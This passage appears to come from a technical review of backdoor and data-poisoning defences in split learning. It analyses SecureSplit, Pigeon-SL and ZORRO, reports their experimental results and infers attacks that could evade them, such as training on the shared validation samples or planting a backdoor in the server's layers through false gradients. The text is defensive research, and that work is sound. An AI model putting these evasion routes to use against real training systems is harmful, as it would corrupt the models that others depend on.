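Both filters work only if the poison moves embeddings noticeably. Dou and colleagues tested this with an attack on SecureSplit that searches for the strongest trigger that still falls inside the ball. They assumed the attacker knows the full system, including the median and the radius. Attack success was 5% to 8% with SecureSplit and 78% to 94% without a defence.

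This result is puzzling if the same poison passed the filter, because poison strong enough to plant a backdoor in an undefended model should also plant one in a defended model that trains on it. Either the attackers used a stronger trigger in the undefended test, or the filter removed much of the poison. The second is plausible because UMAP computes a new layout whenever the embeddings change, so a trigger that fell inside the ball in one layout may fall outside the ball in the next. Dou and colleagues don't report how much poison passed, so the test doesn't show whether poison that evades the filter is harmless. Shui and colleagues report no attack designed against ProtoGuard-SL.

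BVBench gives better evidence that current attacks are easy to spot. It uses a simple score, the embedding's largest coordinate relative to the usual range for that client. For effective attacks, the probability that a random poisoned example scored higher than a random clean one (the area under the ROC curve) was close to 1. For attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time, it was only 0.6 to 0.7. It is still unknown whether an attack could be both effective and hard to spot.

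Shui and colleagues, by contrast, show that poisoned and clean examples overlap heavily before they apply their transformation. Part of the difference may arise because the benchmark examines each client's embedding separately, while both filters examine the joined vector as a whole, where normal variation from three other clients can obscure one client's trigger. When the server joins embeddings end to end, as SecureSplit does by default, each coordinate can still be traced to its client, so a filter could find the source of the poison as well as the poisoned examples.

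## Pigeon-SL: choosing the group of clients with the lowest loss on shared samples

*Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) is a defence for sequential split learning with the network split into two parts. The server divides the clients into groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model. The server then measures the loss of every copy on the same samples and continues with the copy that has the lowest loss. The method doesn't try to identify attackers. It evaluates the trained models, whereas SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL evaluate each example by where its embedding lies.

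The loss on shared samples depends on both halves of the network, so it can expose damage to layers the server never receives. In the earlier two-parameter example, an attacker passed on a client part with $a = 0.5$ instead of 1.1, and nothing in the server's own calculations revealed the change. On a shared sample with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, that change would more than triple the loss.

### At least one group without attackers

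The name comes from the pigeonhole principle. If at most $N$ clients are malicious and the server forms $N+1$ groups, at least one group has no malicious clients. The server draws new groups at random in every round.

With nine clients, two of them malicious, there are three groups of three. Whichever group the first attacker is in, two of the eight places left for the second attacker are in that group.

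| Placement of the two attackers | Chance | Clean groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 2/8 = 25% | 2 |
| Different groups | 6/8 = 75% | 1 |

A group picked at random would be clean 42% of the time (0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1/3). The pigeonhole argument guarantees that a clean group exists, but the server can use only the loss to find it.

Krum and SafeSplit require an honest majority, but this argument doesn't. It would hold even with eight attackers among nine clients, though every group would then consist of one client. The worst case, in which only one group is clean, also becomes rare as the number of groups grows. In the hardest test by Park and colleagues, with nine attackers among 20 clients in ten groups of two, only 3% of random draws leave just one clean group, and the average number of clean groups is 2.9.

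### Measuring the loss without the client part

The server supplies the shared samples. Before training, it collects labelled examples from the same distribution as the clients' data and sends them to every client. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Every group starts from the same client part and server part. Within a group, clients train in turn, and each passes the client part on to the next.
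2. The last client in each group runs the shared samples through its client part and sends the resulting smashed data, with labels, to the server.
3. The server runs them through that group's copy of the server part and averages the loss.
4. The server keeps the copy with the lowest loss and discards the others.
5. The last client of the winning group sends its client part to the first client of every new group.

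A malicious client that comes last in its group could answer honestly in step 2 and then pass on altered parameters in step 5. To catch this, before training starts, the first client of each new group runs the shared samples through the client part it received and sends the result to the server. There are $N+1$ of these clients, so at least one is honest. In the toy example, the server has $z = 1.1$ on record and receives $z = 0.5$ from the honest client. If the values differ, the server goes back to the previous round and picks another group's copy.

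The server can infer from a mismatch that a client lied, but not which one. A malicious client that is first in its group can report false values for a good client part, causing the server to discard an honest group's work. With two attackers among nine clients, at least one attacker is first in its group in 58% of rounds. A majority vote can't always identify the liar, because up to $N$ of the $N+1$ first clients may be malicious. Park and colleagues don't discuss false alarms.

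The comparison also covers only the shared samples. Suppose the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, and one corner pixel is black in every shared picture. An attacker can then set that pixel's weights to anything without changing any of the values compared, and the client part may respond strongly to a white dot in that corner. Both weaknesses are inferred from the procedure, not from an experiment.

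### Discarded training

In the nine-client case, the server discards the work of six clients in every round. In general, it keeps $1/(N+1)$ of the clients' work, so preparing for more attackers slows training even if nobody attacks.

A variant called Pigeon-SL+ makes up for the lost updates. After the server chooses a group, that group trains $N$ more times, so the copy of the model that is kept receives as many client turns as in ordinary split learning. With nine clients, the three in the winning group take three turns each, which gives the model nine turns of training per round, but from three clients' data. The other six clients' turns are still discarded, so each round takes fifteen turns in all.

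The table shows how many examples clients process per round, relative to ordinary split learning. The figures are calculated from Park and colleagues' cost formulas and experimental settings, and include the two passes over the shared samples.

| Setting | Groups | Clients whose training survives | Pigeon-SL | Pigeon-SL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 12 clients, 3 malicious | 4 of 3 | 25% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
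| MNIST, 12 clients, 5 malicious | 6 of 2 | 17% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients, 4 malicious | 5 of 4 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients, 9 malicious | 10 of 2 | 10% | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The extra training may weaken the defence. The formulas count no more passes over the shared samples for the winning group than in plain Pigeon-SL, which suggests that the server doesn't measure the loss again after the extra training. If so, a malicious client could behave well until its group has won, then attack during the extra training. If good behaviour made all groups equally likely to win, the winning group in the nine-client case would contain an attacker 58% of the time.

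### Tests with false labels, activations and gradients

Park and colleagues trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with IID data. The clients held all the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, which left the server very little of the model (330 parameters on MNIST, assuming the usual bias terms). This split makes the test demanding, since the results of Khan and colleagues suggest that a large client part favours the attacker.

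The malicious clients used three attacks:

- In label flipping, they shift every label by three.
- In activation tampering, they send a mixture of one tenth honest smashed data and nine tenths random noise, with the noise scaled to the length of the honest data.
- In gradient tampering, they reverse the sign of the gradient the server returns and update the client part with it. The first batch they send is entirely honest, so this comes close to the attack on the client's own layers that a server can't detect from its own calculations.

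Park and colleagues plot their accuracies without giving the numbers, so only the order of the methods is clear. On MNIST with three attackers, ordinary split learning fluctuated strongly from round to round under label flipping and gradient tampering, while both versions of Pigeon-SL trained steadily. Activation tampering did less harm on MNIST. Ordinary split learning converged quickly under it, though Pigeon-SL+ eventually reached a higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with four attackers, activation tampering stopped ordinary split learning from learning at all, but both versions of Pigeon-SL still trained successfully. Adding attackers slowed training and lowered accuracy.

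Park and colleagues' only other baseline was a version of SplitFed with the same grouping and selection added. It learned very slowly on CIFAR-10, even with a learning rate ten times as high, but this reveals little about the defence because both methods select by loss. They did not compare Pigeon-SL with any rival defence. They also report no run without attackers, so the accuracy drop is unknown, and no run in which the server picks a group at random, which would show how much selecting by loss contributes.

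Park and colleagues give a proof that the method converges. It relies on the winning copy's loss being no higher than the clean group's, so each round makes at least as much progress as if the clean group had won. A mixed group can win, and they accept this on the grounds that honest clients must then have dominated its training. That reasoning is sound for an attacker who wants to raise the loss, because an attack that leaves the loss lower than a clean group's has failed.

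### When clean groups lose

In these experiments, the shared samples matched the clients' data very closely. The 3,000 shared samples and 7,000 test samples add up to 10,000, the size of each dataset's standard test set, so the server probably took its samples from the same set as the final test samples.

With non-IID data, the group with the lowest loss may not be a clean one. Clients in a group train one after another, so a clean group may do badly on eight of the ten classes if its last client has data from only two. A mixed group whose last client has more varied data could then have a lower loss. If the shared samples included few rare-disease cases, the rare-disease hospital would raise the loss of every group it joined, and the selected model would seldom include its training.

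The proof allows limited differences between clients' data, but one step assumes that the clean group's average gradient equals, in expectation, the average over all clients. A clean group contains only honest clients, so this assumption requires their data to resemble the attackers' data.

In *FLShield* (2023), a federated-learning defence, clients test models for the server. Honest testers can disagree about the same model because their data differ, so the method compares how the loss for each class has changed since the previous round. Pigeon-SL avoids this disagreement by using the same samples for every group, but measuring the loss for each class could still show that a group was rejected only because of high loss on classes its clients rarely see.

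Validation loss had already given mixed results in ordinary federated learning, where the server has every complete update. Fang and colleagues tested a filter that uses the loss on 100 validation examples to remove harmful client models before aggregation. When the server aggregated with trimmed mean, the test error stayed at 0.12 under an attack built for that rule. With Krum, the attack built for it still raised the error from 0.14 to 0.58. Filters of this kind sometimes increased the error, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest models. The split therefore can't be the only reason this signal is unreliable.

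### The upper bound on attackers

The server must know $N$ in advance. If three of nine clients are malicious and the server still forms three groups, every group contains an attacker in 32% of rounds. Park and colleagues always set $N$ to the true number of attackers, so they did not test what happens when $N$ is too low.

*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani, 2025) selects groups of clients by loss but does not guarantee that any group is free of malicious clients. It divides a SplitFed system into shards, each with its own server and clients. The shard servers test one another's models on their own data, and each shard's score is the median of its model's losses. The average of the best-scoring shards' models starts the next cycle. In the larger test, on non-IID Fashion-MNIST, about 17 of the 36 participants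 (47%) were malicious. The test loss under attack was 0.325, compared with 0.872 for ordinary SplitFed.

Pigeon-SL would need 18 groups of two for that many attackers, whereas this system used six shards of six. Random assignment would leave at least one shard without attackers less than 9% of the time. But after the first cycle, the system puts participants with similar scores in the same shard, which tends to group the attackers together.

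The median is a safeguard only if most of the testers are honest. Sokhankhosh and colleagues choose the first six testers at random, and with 17 attackers among 36 participants, there is only a 39% chance that at least four of the six are honest. The low final loss suggests that later cycles can make up for a bad start, though the researchers don't report how often attackers controlled the median.

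### Shared samples as training data, and backdoors

Every client in Pigeon-SL has the 3,000 shared samples and their labels, so an attacker can train on them. In the CIFAR-10 test, each client holds only 2,500 examples of its own. Honest clients train only on their own data, so an attacker that also trains on the shared samples could lower its group's loss and get the group chosen more often than groups without an attacker. The repeated check wouldn't reveal this, because the attacker passes on the same client part it used in step 2. The server could prevent this by sending fresh samples only after the groups have finished training, but it would then need a steady supply of clean data. None of the three tested attacks exploits the shared samples.

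Park and colleagues also do not test a backdoor, which is the more serious omission. Shabbir and colleagues describe an attack on the same two-part arrangement in which a malicious client trains on both clean and trigger-carrying examples, and the model's overall accuracy stays high.

Experiments by Rieger and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest that a backdoor can have little effect on accuracy, though they used U-shaped split learning. Without a defence, their rectangle backdoor always worked, yet accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of a separate run without an attack. The mix of client data mattered more. With their striped-background backdoor and no defence, accuracy ranged from 59.5% with the least uniform data to 69.4% with IID data. A server that compares groups by average loss could easily mistake the effect of the data mix for that of a backdoor, or the reverse.

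*BaFFLe* (2020), a backdoor detector for federated learning, tracks a finer measure, the error rate of each class, from round to round, because a new backdoor should raise it for one or a few classes. Pigeon-SL's server has the labelled samples for such a test. The test might catch the backdoor that makes the model classify cars in front of stripes as birds, if the shared samples include enough of those cars. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a rectangle that appears in none of the samples.

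If backdoored and clean groups have similar losses on the shared samples, selection gives no protection against a backdoor. In the nine-client case, a group with at least one attacker would win seven rounds in twelve, and on average two ninths of the training that is kept would be malicious, the same share as without selection. The pigeonhole guarantee also covers only a single round. Every group starts from the last winner's copy of the model, so after a backdoored copy wins, even a group of only honest clients starts the next round with a poisoned model.

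## ZORRO: having clients prove that they checked their own layers

Sheybani and colleagues designed ZORRO for the same U-shaped arrangement as SafeSplit. Each client scores its own first and last layers (the head and tail) for signs of a backdoor. A malicious client could lie about its score, so every client must also give the server a cryptographic proof that it ran the check correctly.

The design has to prevent the backdoor without reducing accuracy, and it must never reveal a head or tail to the server. Sheybani and colleagues want no party to have the whole model, because a party that had it could use the parameters to infer private data. As described earlier, nobody knows the trigger in advance, each party sees only part of the model, and sequential training makes updates hard to compare. The proof only stops clients from cheating on the check, so everything else depends on the score.

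### Proving a calculation on secret numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing anything else about them. The prover first commits to the numbers, which fixes them without disclosing them, and then proves that a stated calculation on them gives the claimed result.

ZORRO's proofs use a technique called vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE). For each secret number $u$, the prover holds a tag $w$ and the verifier holds a random key $v$. The verifier also has one secret global key $\Delta$, and the values satisfy

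$$w = v + u\Delta,$$

in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Take 101 as a toy prime, with $u = 5$, $\Delta = 7$ and $v = 20$, so that $w = 55$. To pass off its 5 as a 6, the prover would need the tag 62, which it can't compute without knowing $\Delta$. The verifier can't work out $u$ from 7 and 20 either. As *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) explains, its key is random and independent of the secret.

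Additions take little work because each side can add up its own values. Multiplications need an extra exchange between the two parties, so calculations with many multiplications take a lot of work to prove.

Only a party with its own secret $\Delta$ can check such a proof. The prover therefore has to communicate with every verifier, which *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) identifies as a limitation of the technique. ZORRO has two verifiers, the server and the next client. Because the server also checks the proof, a malicious next client cannot accept an accomplice's false proof unnoticed or falsely reject an honest one.

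### One client's turn

1. The client receives the last few checkpoints of the head and tail (three by default), the update that produced each one, and a pointer to the recommended checkpoint. The server sends it a hash, a short fingerprint, of each checkpoint and update.
2. It verifies the previous client's proof and compares the hashes with what it received.
3. It trains from the recommended checkpoint, while the server loads the server part that belongs with it.
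4. It scores its own update and the three it received.
5. It removes the checkpoint with the highest score. Before comparing, it divides the oldest checkpoint's score by 0.7, so that the oldest normally goes.
6. It points to the remaining checkpoint with the lowest score. For this comparison it multiplies the newest score by 0.7, to favour recent training.
7. It sends the server hashes of its new layers and update, and proves to both verifiers that the scores, the removal and the pointer follow from the hashed parameters.
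8. It passes the three remaining checkpoints, their updates and the pointer to the next client.

A failed proof identifies the client responsible, so the server can exclude it or stop the protocol.

To compute a score, the client arranges the changes in its head and tail as an $N \times N$ matrix and applies the discrete cosine transform that SafeSplit uses. It then adds up the absolute values of the low-frequency coefficients:

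$$s = \sum_{p+q<N/2} |X(p,q)|.$$

The client scores each update individually instead of measuring its distance from others, so the method doesn't need an honest majority. It does need at least one benign checkpoint in the list. Training can start from a pretrained model. Alternatively, every client can first train once from the same random model, and the last client then selects the result with the lowest score.

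Proving the transform directly would be slow. In matrix form it is $D = CMC^{\top}$, where $M$ holds the changes and $C$ is a fixed matrix of cosines. The client instead computes $D$ outside the proof and commits to it, and the verifier picks a random vector $r$. The proof then covers only

$$Dr = C\,(M\,(C^{\top} r)),$$

which a wrong $D$ is very unlikely to satisfy. For the ResNet-18 in the main experiment, $N$ is 122. The check needs about 60,000 multiplications, compared with 3.6 million for the full transform. Sheybani and colleagues found it about a hundred times faster.

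### What the score rewards

Suppose the three earlier checkpoints score 10, 9 and 11, and the 10 belongs to the oldest. Dividing by 0.7 raises it to 14.3 when the client decides which checkpoint to remove. The outcome depends on the newest client's score:

| Newest score | Checkpoint removed | Newest score after multiplying by 0.7 | Next client starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Oldest | 8.4 | Newest |
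| 14 | Oldest | 9.8 | The one that scored 9 |
| 30 | Newest | Not needed | The one that scored 9 |

The rule treats a poisoned update that scores 12 like an honest one with the same score. A malicious client can therefore get its model selected if its score is less than about 1.43 times the lowest score among the others. The published pseudocode makes both adjustments before either decision, so a new checkpoint would have to score more than twice as high as the oldest to be removed. This threshold is more lenient than the one in the steps and the proof.

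The adjustment factor has a large effect. Setting it to 0.5 raised attack success to 34.94%. With no adjustment, attack success was zero, but accuracy fell to 23.58% because clients passed over the newest benign checkpoint about 90% of the time. One likely reason is that once a checkpoint gets an unusually low score, later clients keep choosing it over newer ones and restarting from it.

The score mainly measures how large an update is. When Sheybani and colleagues replaced the sum of absolute values with a cosine distance, which ignores size, the results were the same as with no defence. Euclidean length worked about as well as the original. They didn't test a version that scores the raw parameter changes, so it is unclear whether the frequency transform helps. A defence without it would take less computation to prove.

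An honest client with unusual data may also make large changes, so the rare-disease hospital could have to discard its own work and prove that it had done so. In the test with the least uniform data, each client drew 60% of its data from one main class, and accuracy with ZORRO was 36.21%. A hypothetical defence that always identified the poisoned checkpoints reached 36.24%, so the low accuracy came from the data and not from ZORRO's selection.

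### Attack success and accuracy

The standard experiment had ten clients, two of which were malicious and poisoned 75% of their data. Training began from a model already trained for three rounds without an attack. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet tests used 100 clients. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and Forest Cover Type is a table of tree observations. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

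| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ZORRO | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ZORRO under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.29 | 4.45 | 74.63 | 73.02 |
| MNIST | 100.00 | 36.99 | 99.29 | 99.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.00 | 1.38 | 86.65 | 86.22 |
| Forest Cover Type | 87.40 | 0.03 | 99.79 | 99.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.98 | 0.30 | 57.11 | 55.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.96 | 0.07 | 66.36 | 66.90 |

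The abstract claims an attack success rate below 6%, but the MNIST average is clearly higher. In one of the three MNIST runs, the trigger worked every time even though clients had removed every poisoned checkpoint. Sheybani and colleagues then trained three models on clean data and found that each assigned all digits with the white rectangle to a single class, which varied between models. The model in the bad run was probably clean too, and the class it assigned to those digits happened to be the attacker's target. This explanation is convincing, but it means that attack success on MNIST does not reliably show whether a model has a backdoor.

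When the list contained a poisoned checkpoint, clients removed one 86% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 59% of the time on Fashion-MNIST. Attack success still stayed low because a poisoned checkpoint does harm only if the pointer selects it.

Sheybani and colleagues also tried to evade the score. Attackers who disguised their updates with differential privacy, by limiting their size and adding noise, reached 6.20%, slightly above the abstract's limit. Attackers who adjusted their training to the frequency check reached 3.16%, with 73.51% accuracy. The default attack and several other variants produced identical figures, presumably because the pointer never selected a poisoned checkpoint and the honest clients therefore trained the same series of models each time.

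That is a good result for ZORRO, but the frequency attack may not have been a hard test. Clients removed its checkpoints 94.66% of the time, exactly as often as those of the default attack, which suggests that the adjustment barely lowered the scores. Sheybani and colleagues don't report how strongly the adjustment limited the attackers' updates.

### Proof time and communication

ZORRO's proofs cover only the client's part of the model, which was small in these experiments. The ResNet-18 head and tail together had 14,666 parameters, and the largest client part in the accuracy tests had 419,336.

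According to the abstract, the overhead is less than 10 seconds for a client part with one million parameters. Communication stayed below 200 megabytes for client parts with up to ten million parameters. Sheybani and colleagues measured the prover's time on a server with a terabyte of memory, using 1, 25 and 100 threads. They don't report verification time separately.

They also ran the training, but not the proof, on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. Training the largest model used 860 megabytes of memory there. The proof needed up to 943 megabytes, which fits on a device with four gigabytes, but how long the proof would take there is unknown.

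The delay also adds up, because clients take turns. If each proof took ten seconds and had to finish before the next client could start, a round would take an extra 100 seconds with ten clients and nearly three hours with a thousand.

### What the proof leaves out

An accepted proof shows that the client applied the stated scoring rule to parameters that match the hashes, but not that it trained on unpoisoned data. A client can label pictures that contain the trigger as birds, train on them exactly as instructed, and then prove its update's true score. If the score is low enough, the next client continues training from the backdoored model.

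The proof also doesn't connect the hashed layers to the smashed data and gradients that the client sent during training, and ZORRO doesn't check the server's layers. A malicious client could leave its head and tail unchanged and use false gradients to train a backdoor into the server's layers. Its score would be 0, the lowest possible. Under the published rule, its checkpoint would then stay in the list, because dividing 0 by 0.7 doesn't raise it, and honest clients would keep restarting from the backdoored model. The server learns the lowest score and might detect a 0, but the attacker could avoid this by making a tiny change to its head or tail.

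This attack is an inference from the protocol, and Sheybani and colleagues describe no test of it. But Rieger and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a backdoor has to change the server's layers, so the attack deserves testing. Sheybani and colleagues suggest combining ZORRO with a defence on the server, and the attack makes this look necessary.

Other systems require proof of the training itself. *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires each party in feature-split learning to prove that it computed its embeddings and updates correctly from data it committed to at the start. This would expose fabricated embeddings and skipped calculations, but not false data in the original commitment. Zheng and colleagues assume that an outside process guarantees the data is authentic.

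Proving every training step also takes far longer than proving one check per turn. For LeNet, a small image network, a step with eight examples took 49 seconds to prove on a 32-core machine. At that rate, proving one pass through MNIST's training set would take over four days. Zheng and colleagues reduced a LeNet round to about 1.3 seconds by using GPUs and running proofs alongside later training.

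In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025), clients and servers prove their work on every batch. However, the proof covers a weighted update of the values at the cut, not a pass through the network's layers, so it can't establish that a client computed its activations from real inputs.

### Giving the server the client part instead

Having clients send their heads and tails to the server would be much simpler. The server could then compute the scores itself, and no client could falsify them. At four bytes per parameter, the ResNet-18 client part is about 59 kilobytes, and the largest client part tested is about 1.7 megabytes.

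With the complete model and some labelled examples, the server could also measure the loss, track errors by class, or compute a reference update as FLTrust does. It could try new tests as researchers discovered new attacks. ZORRO gives the server proof that clients followed one rule, but only the clients can inspect the parameters further.

Giving the server the head and tail weakens clients' privacy. With the head, the server can search for inputs that reproduce the smashed data it received. With the tail, it can finish each prediction, and once the model is accurate, those predictions reveal most of the labels that the U-shaped arrangement is meant to hide.

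It is less certain how much privacy ZORRO preserves. Alaa and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can reconstruct private information from smashed data even when clients keep their layers to themselves. Thapa and colleagues considered the client's part of the model easier to infer when it is small, which is when ZORRO's proofs take the least computation. Each client also receives three sets of heads and tails unencrypted, whereas ordinary sequential training passes on one. If a single client shared them with the server, the server would have the complete model. Sheybani and colleagues assume that no client does this.

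Clients could instead send their heads and tails to a separate operator that never receives smashed data, like the fed server in SplitFed. That operator could inspect the layers directly, without proofs, but clients would have to trust it not to collude with the main server. ZORRO already relies on every client not to collude with the main server.
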